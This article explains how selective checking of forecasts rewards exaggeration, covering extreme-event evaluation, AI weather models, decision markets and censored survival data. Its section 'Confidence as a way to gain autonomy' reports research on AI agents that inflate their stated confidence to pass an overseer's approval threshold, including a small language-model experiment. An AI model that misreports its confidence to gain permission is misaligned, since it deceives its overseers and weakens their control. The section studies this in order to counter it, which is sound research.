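Suppose the payer checks a forecast with probability a if the event happens and with probability b if it doesn't, and an unchecked forecast earns nothing. As with the hidden flag, the forecaster does best to report the probability of the event among checked cases. For a forecaster with belief p, the event and a check come together with probability pa, and a non-event and a check with probability (1 − p)b, so the best report is

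pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

In terms of odds, the forecaster multiplies their honest odds by a/b.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.1, and the payer checks every event (a = 1) but only a tenth of non-events (b = 0.1). The forecaster's best report is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53. Under the Brier reward, this report earns 0.143 on average, about a third more than the 0.108 earned by the honest report. With the same checking rates, the best report is about 0.09 for a belief of 0.01 and about 0.91 for a belief of 0.5.

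If the payer never checks non-events, b is zero and the formula gives 1 for every belief above zero. So a forecaster who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening does best by reporting a probability of 1.

When forecasts are judged only after extreme events, even an ideal forecaster gains by exaggerating, unless they are already certain of the outcome. With the hidden flag, the forecaster could have become honest by learning what the payer knew, but here they would need to know the outcome, which nobody can see in advance.

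If a and b are both above zero, a payer who knows the ratio a/b could divide the reported odds by it and recover 0.1 from a report of 0.53. But this works only if the forecaster also knows the ratio and exploits it fully. The same correction would turn an honest report of 0.1 into 0.011.

The same problem arises when the forecaster states a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Lerch and colleagues take the general result from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. Suppose the payer multiplies a proper score by w(y), where y is the outcome, and the forecaster believes that outcomes have density g(y). The forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). Unless w is constant, this generally differs from g, so the weighted score is improper.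 The formula for a and b is the special case with two outcomes.

If the payer scores only outcomes above some level, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their own distribution with everything below that level cut off and the rest scaled up. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) gives an example with single-number forecasts. A weather agency asks for the expected rainfall in each hour but scores only the hours with at least 20 mm. The forecast with the best expected score is then always 20 mm or more, even for an hour that will almost certainly stay dry.

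### A bad forecaster who wins

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal that a good forecaster can see and unpredictable noise. The signal has a variance of 1/3 and the noise 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and describes the remaining uncertainty correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast, or 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

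The table gives two kinds of error, so lower numbers are better. The first is the squared error of a single-number forecast. The second is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a forecast of the whole distribution. It takes the squared error of the stated probability that the outcome will not exceed a threshold, and adds up these errors over all possible thresholds.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
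|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best over the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06, of which only a third, about 0.69, comes from the signal. The rest is noise that happened to be positive. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.37 too low on average, while the extremist is only 1.13 too high.

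When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on extreme events alone. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, and they suggest earthquakes and the economy as likely examples.

They also compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and mid-2011. The simplest predicts growth from its own recent values, using fixed coefficients. A more flexible version lets the coefficients and the volatility drift over time. Over all quarters, the flexible model had a lower CRPS for growth, at 0.292 against 0.330 one quarter ahead and 0.329 against 0.359 four quarters ahead. Among quarters with growth below 0.1%, the simple model had the lower score, at 0.654 against 0.659 one quarter ahead and 0.870 against 0.970 four quarters ahead. The first gap is negligible and the second is based on about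 11 quarters, so neither is a good reason to choose the simple model.

Among high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. The simple model's CRPS, for example, fell from 0.214 to 0.157 at the longer range. Forecasts are rarely more accurate at longer range, and Lerch and colleagues treat this result as another effect of selecting on the outcome.

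Some evidence suggests the same pattern among people. In a 2010 study cited by Lerch and colleagues, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economic forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Weighting the quiet cases

If the payer knows a and b, inverse-probability weights restore the incentive to report honestly. Each checked event is weighted by 1/a and each checked non-event by 1/b, so in the example events count once and non-events ten times. The weights cancel a and b, and the best report is again 0.1. Only the ratio of the weights has to be right for honest reporting to be best.

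Courts and newspapers can't use this remedy. Nobody knows how likely a journalist would have been to examine a forecast for a year without an extreme event, and if that probability is zero, no weight can make up for the missing cases.

A payer with complete records can create a known b by reviewing every disaster and a random tenth of the other cases. With 1,000 forecasts and 100 disasters, that means 190 reviews on average. But in many fields, learning that no disaster happened takes no extra work, so the payer can score every forecast. Lerch and colleagues conclude that considering all available cases is arguably the only remedy. Sampling is more useful when confirming that no disaster happened takes a lot of work. Other methods are needed when outcomes go missing over time, as with patients who leave a study.

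### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A payer may still care more about floods than drizzle. Threshold-weighted scores allow this without rewarding exaggeration. The version that Gneiting and Ranjan studied starts from the CRPS and multiplies the squared error at each threshold z by a weight w(z):

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Each squared error is the Brier score, in its original form as an error, for one yes-or-no question. An honest distribution minimises the expected error on every question, so it also minimises any weighted sum of those expected errors. This holds because the payer sets the weight for each question in advance, so the weights don't depend on the outcome.

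Suppose w(z) is 1 for thresholds of at least r and 0 below. If the outcome turns out to be below r, the score becomes

∫ (1 − F(z))² dz, taken over z ≥ r,

which penalises any probability that the forecaster placed above r. A payer who looks only at disasters never charges for these false alarms. The expression doesn't contain y, so the payer needs to know only that the outcome stayed below r, not its exact value.

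In the simulation, where lower scores are better, the extremist's threshold-weighted score for the top 5% was 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.019 for the unconditional one. For weak growth one quarter ahead, the flexible economic model again scored better, at 0.052 against 0.062.

The all-or-nothing weight is proper but not strictly proper, because the score does not depend on how the forecaster spreads probability below r. A weight that rises gradually and never reaches zero avoids this. Small samples cause a more serious problem, because if no outcome exceeds r, the forecast that put the least probability above r scores best, even if it badly underestimated the risk.

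Lerch and colleagues showed this with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes were fairly common. As they raised r, tests based on threshold-weighted scores increasingly ranked a forecast that made extremes too rare above one closer to the truth. Across their experiments, threshold-weighted scores did not consistently identify the better forecast more often than ordinary scores did. Their main use is probably to express which errors matter to the user, rather than to get more information out of a few disasters.

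For single-number forecasts, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy. Taggart found one by splitting the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, so that an honest forecast of the mean minimises the expected value of each. With a threshold of 20 mm, the high part is zero when both the forecast and the rainfall are below 20 mm and equals the ordinary squared error when both are above it. A miss, with 15 mm forecast and 25 mm observed, scores 25, and a false alarm, with 25 mm forecast and 15 mm observed, scores 75.

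Such scores can reveal differences that an overall average hides. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) mentions a comparison in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error.

### Grouping by forecast instead of by outcome

Reviewers often want to know whether a forecaster is reliable when the stakes are high, but even perfectly calibrated forecasts fail a test that covers only the disasters. Tichy (2023) shows why in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using the example of a supermarket that predicts the sales of thousands of products. Every product has some chance of selling, so its predicted average is above zero, and the forecast is too high whenever a product sells nothing that day. The day's best sellers will mostly have sold more than predicted.

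Yes-or-no forecasts behave the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 10% and another 100 a probability of 50%, and that 10 of the first group and 50 of the second happen. The probabilities match how often the events happened in both groups. But a critic who looked only at the 60 events that happened would see an average forecast of 43% and conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

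Tichy recommends grouping the cases by forecast. About 10% of the cases given 10% should happen, and about half of those given 50%. This removes the bias, but it tests only whether the probabilities can be trusted, not whether they are informative. A forecaster who said 30% for all 200 cases would also pass, since 60 of them happened.

The reviewer also has to include all the groups. Taggart imagines that the weather agency compares two systems, A and B, only in hours when A predicts at least 20 mm. The people running A could then cap their forecasts at 19.9 mm and avoid any further comparison. If the agency instead compares the systems whenever either one predicts at least 20 mm, the people running B can report 20 whenever they expect that number to score better than A's forecast, even if their honest forecast is lower.

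### Record-breaking weather

The dilemma matters in a current dispute about whether AI models can predict record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all cases in 2020. When only the places and times with record-breaking weather were counted, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges.

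They knew about the dilemma and repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of the AI model GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES again did better, although there were far fewer such cases.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored HRES and three AI models in several ways on the same data from 2022. Its figures for heat records show what a review of only the observed records leaves out.

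| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records and generally ranked first when only observed records counted, but it also predicted one and a half times as many records as occurred. Under Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalizes false alarms more and rewards forecasts of the mean, which AI models trained on squared error learn to produce. Biegert and colleagues also found that the forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and that the models differed mainly in calibration.

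In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI models that produce many possible forecasts, rather than a single number, with the European Centre's set of physics forecasts. They scored every case over land in 2022, whether or not a record was broken. Three days ahead, the Brier score of the AI model WeatherNext 2 for record heat was 24% better than that of the physics forecasts. The AI models also scored better against measurements from weather stations, though by a smaller margin at that range. With ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, as the reference, the physics forecasts did better at some ranges.

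The evidence from proper scores therefore favours the AI models for record heat, even though they do poorly when only observed records are counted. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind records, and their heat results cover a single year.

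## Decision markets, where the forecast affects what gets checked

At L'Aquila, the earthquake determined which forecasts people went back to examine, but the forecasts themselves can also determine this. Suppose a company asks experts how likely each of two projects is to make a profit, then goes ahead with the more promising one. It will never learn how the other project would have turned out, so it can't score the forecasts about it. An expert who talks the company out of a project therefore prevents their own forecast about it from being scored.

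The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 for choices of this kind. A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each possible action, in which experts forecast what would happen if the decision maker took that action. In Hanson's version, the decision maker looks at the final forecasts, picks an action, pays out on that action's market and cancels the others. The forecasts affect which action the decision maker takes, but not the chance that a given action succeeds. Forecasts that also change that chance raise a further problem.

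### How an expert gains by misleading

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire one of two developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. In markets like this, experts earn the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

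If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B and cancels the market for A. The expert earns zero because they added nothing to the forecast for B. If the expert also lowers B to 65%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert's expected Brier reward is 0.01, the squared difference between 0.6 and 0.7. The lie about B doesn't reduce the expert's reward, because nobody will find out how B would have done.

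The expert may even profit by getting a project chosen that they know to be overrated. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 1/9 under the Brier reward for correcting the solar forecast.

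Othman and Sandholm first described this problem in 2010, for a single expert. They also showed that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly better for the expert than any other report.

### Dividing by the probability of the action

Chen and her co-authors repair the incentive in two steps. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every action some probability, and then divides the payment by the probability of the action taken. Write φ for these probabilities and D for the improvement in score that the expert's forecast brings in each market. The expert's expected payment is

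φ(A) × E[D(A)]/φ(A) + φ(B) × E[D(B)]/φ(B) = E[D(A)] + E[D(B)].

This is what the expert would expect to earn if the manager could hire both developers and pay out on both markets. An honest forecast maximises each term, so it maximises the sum.

The selection probabilities cancel even though they depend on the reports. The manager can wait for the final forecasts and then give the developer they favor a 90% or 99% chance of getting the job. An expert who changes the forecasts also changes these chances, but weighting divides each chance by itself, whatever its value. When a coin toss decided whether each forecast was checked, the report had no effect on the selection probability, so the payer could leave it in the formula. Here the report does affect it, so the payer has to remove it by weighting. Independence between the check and the report is therefore sufficient for honest reporting,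 but not necessary. With weights, the payer only has to know the probability, keep it above zero, and make sure that the draw is independent of the outcome given the reports.

The table shows what the expert in the hiring example can expect to earn under the Brier reward.

| How the manager chooses and pays | Honest report | B lowered to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the one with the better forecast | 0 | 0.0100 |
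| Hires that one 90% of the time, without weights | 0.0010 | 0.0068 |
| Hires that one 90% of the time, with weights | 0.0100 | −0.0125 |

Randomness alone doesn't make lying unprofitable. In the second row, the manager sometimes hires B and catches the lie, but too rarely to outweigh the gain from getting A hired. In the third row, a payment that depends on B is multiplied by ten if the manager hires B against the forecasts, so lying is no longer profitable.

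Every scheme must give every action some chance of being taken, which is the positivity requirement again. Suppose two experts agree about everything except an action that the decision maker will never take. Any given report earns both of them the same amount on average, so the same report is best for both, and it can't be honest for both. For a single expert, Chen and her co-authors found rules that give an action no chance after certain forecasts, but an arbitrarily small change to any such forecast can make the rule give every action some chance again. They doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

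The proof covers an expert who considers one forecast at a time. Someone who can trade repeatedly may gain by misleading other traders first and correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets. Chen and colleagues also do not settle how well a decision market combines different experts' knowledge when information about one action is relevant to another. When such information is irrelevant to other actions, a decision market gives the same incentives as a separate prediction market for each action.

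### The price of taking worse actions

The decision maker must sometimes do what the experts advise against. If the manager hires B with 90% probability and A with 10%, the average chance that the project finishes on time falls from 80% to 79%. This loss is small, but it would be much larger if one of the options were a dangerous drug or a ruinous investment. The manager must also hire A when the draw picks A. If experts suspect that the manager would draw again until B came up, they have the same reason to mislead as they would without a random draw.

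Making the worse action rarer reduces this loss but increases the weights. If the manager hires A only 1% of the time, payments in the market for A are multiplied by 100. An honest expert who raises A from 60% to 70% earns nothing in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, they gain 7 points if A finishes on time and lose 13 if not. The average gain is still 0.01 points, but the standard deviation is 0.92, about 90 times the average. An expert who dislikes risk may well prefer to leave A's forecast at 60%.

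The decision maker's budget also limits how small an action's probability can be. Since each expert is paid only for improving on the previous forecast, the total payment before weighting is the difference between the scores of the final and opening forecasts. If every market opens at 50%, the Brier reward can rise by at most 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Weighting divides this by the action's probability, so a decision maker who can pay at most 5 points must give every action a probability of at least 0.25/5, or 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero. They recommend making the best action as likely as the budget allows, since the expected payment to experts doesn't depend on how the decision maker chooses.

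Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used these weighted scores to train simulated agents that each held part of the relevant information. The agents learned to solve a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly sees some information, picks an action and observes only that action's result. Such agents can go through many rounds and average out noise that would matter a great deal to a company making one decision.

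### Traders who pay in advance

With weighted scores, an expert may owe the decision maker a large sum after an unlucky draw. Wang and Pfeiffer designed securities in 2021 that avoid this. A trader buys securities on a particular outcome of a particular action. If the decision maker takes that action and the outcome follows, each security pays 1/φ dollars, where φ is the probability of taking that action. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the trader loses the purchase price.

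The expected payment for a given forecast is the same as with weighted scores, but different people bear the risks. One example scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Both markets open at 50%, and the trader moves one outcome of the first action to 88% and one outcome of the second to 73% by buying two securities in the first market and one in the second, for a total of $2.05. If the first action has a 1% chance of being chosen, the largest possible losses are as follows.

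| | Trader | Market creator |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | $143 | $57 |
| Securities | $2.05 | $198 |

The trader can lose only the purchase price, but the market creator may have to pay $100 on each of the two securities in the first market. Traders can buy many more, so no sum set aside in advance is sure to cover the creator's loss. Wang and Pfeiffer show that outside insurers could take over part of this risk, but the decision maker must still give every action some chance of being chosen.

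### Forecasting a stand-in for the outcome

A decision maker who always wants to take the best action can score experts on how well they forecast evidence about an action, rather than the action's outcome. In Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision maker has private evidence about one of the actions, such as a noisy test result. The experts forecast this evidence, and the decision maker scores their forecasts against it. The decision maker then combines the forecasts with the evidence and takes the action that looks best. Some forecasts still go unscored because the evidence concerns only one action, but the experts' reports don't affect which ones.

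In their simulations, the evidence is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who believes that the action will succeed with probability p should therefore forecast positive evidence with probability

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = 1/3 + p/3.

A belief of 0.8 becomes a forecast of 0.6, and the decision maker can work backwards from 0.6 to 0.8. However, a difference of 0.3 between two beliefs shrinks to 0.1 in the forecasts, and the Brier penalty depends on the square of that difference. Because the evidence used for scoring is weak, an expert who misrepresents their belief about the action loses only a ninth as much as they would if the decision maker could score them on the outcome itself.

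The method also needs evidence that is independent of the experts' information, given the action's true quality. If the decision maker and the experts have all read the same misleading article, the experts can forecast the evidence well and still be wrong about the action. This condition held in the simulations, and the agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information.

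Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two variations for a decision maker who has no private evidence. In the first, one expert acts as an adviser and gets a share of the profits as a reason to tell the truth, while the other experts forecast what the adviser knows. In the second, the decision maker chooses two experts and pays them for agreeing with each other, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Both variations fail if the people who supply the evidence collude with the forecasters.

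### Asking for a recommendation

The decision maker may not need a forecast for every action. A company could ask one expert which project to choose and what to expect from it, and then always follow the advice. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments would make the expert answer both questions honestly.

Under the ordinary Brier reward, an honest forecast earns 0.76 on average for a project with a 60% chance of success and 1 for a project that is certain to fail. The expert therefore prefers to recommend the second project and predict its failure.

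Adding a point for success solves the problem. If the expert reports probability q for the recommended project, the payment is

Y − (q − Y)² = 2qY − q².

If a project's true chance of success is p, the expert does best by reporting p honestly, which earns p² on average. Recommending the project with a 60% chance now earns the expert 0.36 on average, and recommending the one with no chance earns nothing, so the expert recommends the project most likely to succeed. In the hiring example, recommending B earns 0.64 and recommending A earns 0.49.

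The same payment arises if the expert can buy shares in the project. Suppose a full share pays $2 if the project succeeds, and the expert can buy any fraction of it at a price that rises steadily from zero to $2 per share. The expert keeps buying until the price reaches the share's expected value, so the amount they buy reveals the probability of success. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment scheme that works offers shares in this way, at a fixed schedule of prices. Giving the expert shares for free also gets an honest recommendation, but it gives them no reason to forecast accurately. The same is true of the score that Boeken and colleagues base on the decision maker's utility, because every forecast that leads to the same action earns the same score.

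When outcomes can take more than two values and the decision maker always takes the recommended action, a scheme that gets honest recommendations can strictly reward accuracy only about that action's expected utility. A company can find out what profit to expect, but it can't also reward the expert for giving the right chance of bankruptcy, because rewarding such details would make actions with predictable details more attractive to recommend. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected utility determines the whole distribution, so the company can reward accuracy about all of it for the recommended project. It still learns nothing about how good the rejected projects were.

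Several experts are harder to handle than one, partly because they may give conflicting advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that the decision maker must not let any of them sell shares short, because an expert who profits when a project fails has a reason to recommend a bad one.

### When confident forecasts get more checks

Checks can depend on the report even when nobody has an action to choose. A payer may prefer to check confident claims, for example, because people are more likely to rely on them. Suppose the payer checks a report of q with probability q, and an unchecked report earns nothing. A forecaster with a belief of 0.6 who receives 1 minus the squared error after a check can expect

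q × [0.76 − (q − 0.6)²].

The average score is highest at q = 0.94. This exaggerated report scores 0.61 on average and the honest one 0.46, because a check usually adds to the score and confident reports are checked more often.

Now suppose the payer leaves out the 1 and simply charges the squared error. The expected payment becomes

−q × [0.24 + (q − 0.6)²],

which is negative for every report above zero. The best report is 0, which the payer never checks. The same forecaster with the same belief reports near-certainty under one version of the Brier score and impossibility under the other.

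With random checks, adding a constant to the score made no difference, because every report received it equally often. In a decision market, the constant determines whether a forecaster expects to gain or lose from a check. For a belief of 0.6, a constant of 0.24 makes the honest report as good as any other, but a report of 0 is then equally good, and other beliefs would need different constants.

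Weights remove the problem only if every report has some chance of being checked. If the payer checks a report of q with probability q and divides the score by q, a report of 0 is never checked, so under the fine it remains the best report. The payer can fix this by checking with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, which gives even a report of 0 a 5% chance of a check, and dividing the score by that probability. The expected payment is then 0.76 − (q − 0.6)² in the first version and −0.24 − (q − 0.6)² in the second, and both are highest at q = 0.6.

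| Chance of a check and weighting | Best report if a check pays 1 minus the squared error | Best report if a check pays minus the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| q, no weights | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.05 + 0.95q, no weights | 0.93 | 0 |
| q, with weights | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.05 + 0.95q, with weights | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The floor does very little without the weights. It also limits their size, since no check can count more than 20 times.

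### Confidence as a way to gain autonomy

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a related problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A coding agent might report 92% confidence in a change, and a human overseer might let it proceed if that number is above some threshold. In their model, the agent's reports are distorted because its reward is higher when it gets permission to act. Missing checks aren't the cause, since the overseer learns the outcome and scores every report.

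Suppose permission requires a report of at least 0.8 and the true chance of success is 0.6. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 worsens the expected Brier score by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. If permission adds more than 0.04 to the reward, the exaggerated report is best. A rule under which the chance of permission rises smoothly with the reported probability also leads to exaggeration, by an amount that depends on how steeply that chance rises at the honest report.

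In a decision market, the payer sets the whole payment and can apply inverse-probability weights by dividing it by the probability of the action taken. Lovén and colleagues point out that this randomised repair isn't possible when the agent's gain from acting is part of the task itself.

*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) proves a more general limit for human experts. A firm asks an expert about future demand before deciding whether to expand, and it will observe demand whatever it decides. The expert cares about the decision, but the firm doesn't know how much. If the firm asks only for the expert's belief, no payment scheme can keep every such expert exactly honest unless the firm ignores the report when it decides.

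An overseer who knows the size of the forecaster's stake can still make good decisions from exaggerated reports. Suppose the overseer wants to approve tasks with at least a 60% chance of success, and the stake, which is the value of permission to the forecaster, is 0.04. Lovén and colleagues show that the overseer should set the approval threshold at 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8. For tasks between 0.6 and 0.8, the forecaster's best report is exactly 0.8, and for tasks below 0.6 the penalty for exaggerating outweighs the gain. The overseer approves the right tasks but can't tell a 60% chance from a 79% one. This works only if the stake is the same for every task and no larger than (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, since the threshold can't be higher than 1.

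They tested the mechanism on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, with 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model produced up to 32 answers to each question, and its confidence in an answer came from the probabilities it gave to the words. A program selected the answer with the best total of Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a threshold. When the bonus had four times the weight of the Brier score, the squared error of the selected answers was 41% higher than without a bonus. With a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers to hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program took a single answer without selection.

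Two other models gave similar results. However, the experimenters built the bonus into the selection program, which had access to the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how selection affects confidence when such a bonus exists, but it does not measure how large the bonus is for agents in actual use.

As one solution, Lovén and colleagues propose having a separate model produce the confidence estimate and training it only on accuracy, with no reward for getting permission. That model would need as much information about the task as the agent has. Errors in its estimates would matter most near the threshold, where even a small one can let through a task that the overseer wanted to stop.

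## Survival predictions with patients lost to follow-up

A hospital may never learn whether a patient survived, whereas a weather service can look up what happened on quiet days. Checking a prediction of five-year survival can take five years, and some patients move away or stop coming to appointments in that time, or the study closes before their five years are up. The researchers then know only that the patient was alive at the last contact, which statisticians call right-censoring. Nobody chose which outcomes would be observed, so anyone who wants to weight the scores has to estimate each patient's probability of having a known outcome from the same incomplete records.

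### Counting each known survivor twice

In a hypothetical study of 100 patients with the same outlook, 40 die in the first year, before anyone has left. Of the 60 survivors, 30 leave in year three, and the other 30 stay and are alive after five years. If the patients who left did as well as those who stayed, five-year survival is 60%. But the researchers know the five-year outcome of only 70 patients, of whom 30 survived, so counting only those patients gives 30/70, or 43%.

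The known cases contain too many deaths, even though patients left for reasons unrelated to their health. A patient who dies early has little time to leave first, while a survivor has to stay for five years to count. So the chance that a forecast gets checked depends on the outcome, as it does when people review forecasts only after disasters. The study records every death but only half of the survivals, so counting each known survivor twice corrects the imbalance and gives 60 survivors out of 100.

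Erika Graf and her co-authors built this idea into the Brier score in 1999. Survival researchers use the score as an error, so lower is better. Let s be the predicted probability that a patient survives beyond time t, and let G(u) be the chance that a patient has not left the study by time u. In the form given by Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, each patient contributes

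s² × 1{died by t, death recorded} / G(T) + (1 − s)² × 1{seen alive after t} / G(t),

where T is the time of death and 1{...} is again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first term penalises a high survival prediction for a patient who died, and the second penalises a low one for a patient who lived. A patient who leaves before t contributes nothing.

The two terms have different denominators because the study records a death if the patient stays until the death, but records a survival only if the patient stays until t. Dividing each term by the chance that the patient stays that long cancels this chance on average, by the weighting identity, so the best prediction is again the true probability of survival. This requires that leaving is independent of the time of death, given the patient's features, and that G(t) is above zero.

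### Estimating who would have stayed

Statisticians usually estimate G with the Kaplan-Meier method, developed to estimate survival from incomplete follow-up. Here they treat departure as the event and death as what cuts observation short. Each time someone leaves, they multiply the current estimate by the share of patients under observation who stay.

In the example, G stays at 1 until year three, when 30 of the 60 patients still under observation leave and G falls to 0.5. The denominator excludes the 40 patients who died, because they could no longer leave. If a researcher divided the 30 departures by all 100 patients, G would be 0.7, each survivor would get a weight of 1.43 instead of 2, and a prediction of 0.52 would score best.

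This method uses one curve for everyone. Thomas Gerds and Martin Schumacher warned in 2006 that such a curve can be wrong when departures depend on patients' features. Suppose 100 patients live near the hospital and 100 live far away, survival is the same in both groups, and only the distant patients leave.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Die in year one | 40 | 40 |
| Leave in year three | 0 | 30 |
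| Known to be alive after five years | 60 | 30 |
| Best prediction with one curve for everyone | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Best prediction with a curve for each group | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Across both groups, 30 of 120 patients leave, so the pooled G is 0.75 and every known survivor gets a weight of 4/3. These weights give the correct overall survival rate but count nearby survivors too heavily and distant ones too lightly. As a result, a false model that predicts 0.67 for nearby patients and 0.50 for distant ones scores 0.233, which is better than the 0.240 scored by a true model that predicts 0.60 for everyone.

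Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, simulated a more extreme case with a million patients. All had the same survival curve, but 90% tended to leave early and 10% never left. At the time of scoring, a patient in the larger group had about a 2% chance of not having left. Each known survivor in that group should therefore have counted about 55 times, but the pooled curve implies a weight of less than 9. A false model that underestimated survival in the larger group scored 0.204, and the true model scored 0.220.

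One repair is to estimate G separately for each kind of patient, with a statistical model that uses their features. Rindt and colleagues point out that researchers must then choose a model of departures before they can choose a model of survival. *Inverse-Weighted Survival Games* (Han, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how each model is needed to score the other. Deaths hide some departures just as departures hide some deaths, so a weighted score for the model of departures needs weights from the survival model.

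Han and colleagues show that training both models to minimise the sum of their weighted scores doesn't work, because a wrong pair of models can get a lower total than the true pair. Each model supplies the weights for the other's score, so training can lower the total by shrinking those weights, for example by overestimating how many patients stay. They instead train each model to minimise only its own score, treating the weights supplied by the other model as fixed. If both models are correct, changing either one alone can't improve its score. In simulations with little training data, this method produced better Brier scores than maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit survival models. With enough data, the two performed about equally well.

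Detailed models of departures can also produce very small values of G, and one patient may then dominate the score. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights, for instance at 100, so that no patient counts as more than 100. The cap makes the score less noisy but adds some bias.

### Patients who can count only by dying

Many patients leave the records because the study closes. Someone who joined two years before the closing date cannot be observed alive at five years, so they enter the five-year score only if they die within those two years. The prediction that scores best for this patient is therefore a survival probability of zero. Weights can't correct this, because the patient has no chance of being followed for five years.

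A model can exploit the problem if the patients' features reveal when they joined. In a simulation by Kvamme and Borgan, everyone had the same survival curve, with about 43% surviving to the end of the period. They trained a neural network to predict survival at each time while ignoring everyone whose follow-up had already ended. Given a feature that revealed each person's closing time, the network made predictions that followed the true curve up to that time and then fell to nearly zero. These predictions scored worse than the true curve on complete outcomes but better on the weighted Brier score, both with the pooled estimate of G and with the correct closing times.

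Kvamme and Borgan designed that simulation as a worst case. When closing times depended on the features in a complicated way, the network couldn't learn the relationship well enough to benefit, and a standard survival model scored better under every estimated set of weights. When the relationship was simpler, the network again got better weighted scores despite worse predictions.

The same reversal probably occurred in real data from KKBox, a music-streaming service, where the event was a customer leaving. At longer horizons, the network that ignored customers with incomplete records scored better under pooled weights. Under weights from a more detailed model, the survival model mostly scored better, but this depended on the cap and reversed at the longest horizons.

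A simpler method is possible if the closing time is known for everyone, including those who died. Kvamme and Borgan score a five-year prediction only for people who joined at least five years before the study closed. Whether someone counts then depends only on when they joined, so the score needs no weights. This version ranked the true curve first in the worst-case simulation and the survival model first on the KKBox data. It doesn't cover patients who drop out for other reasons, because nobody knows when a patient who died would otherwise have dropped out.

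### Is the weighted score proper?

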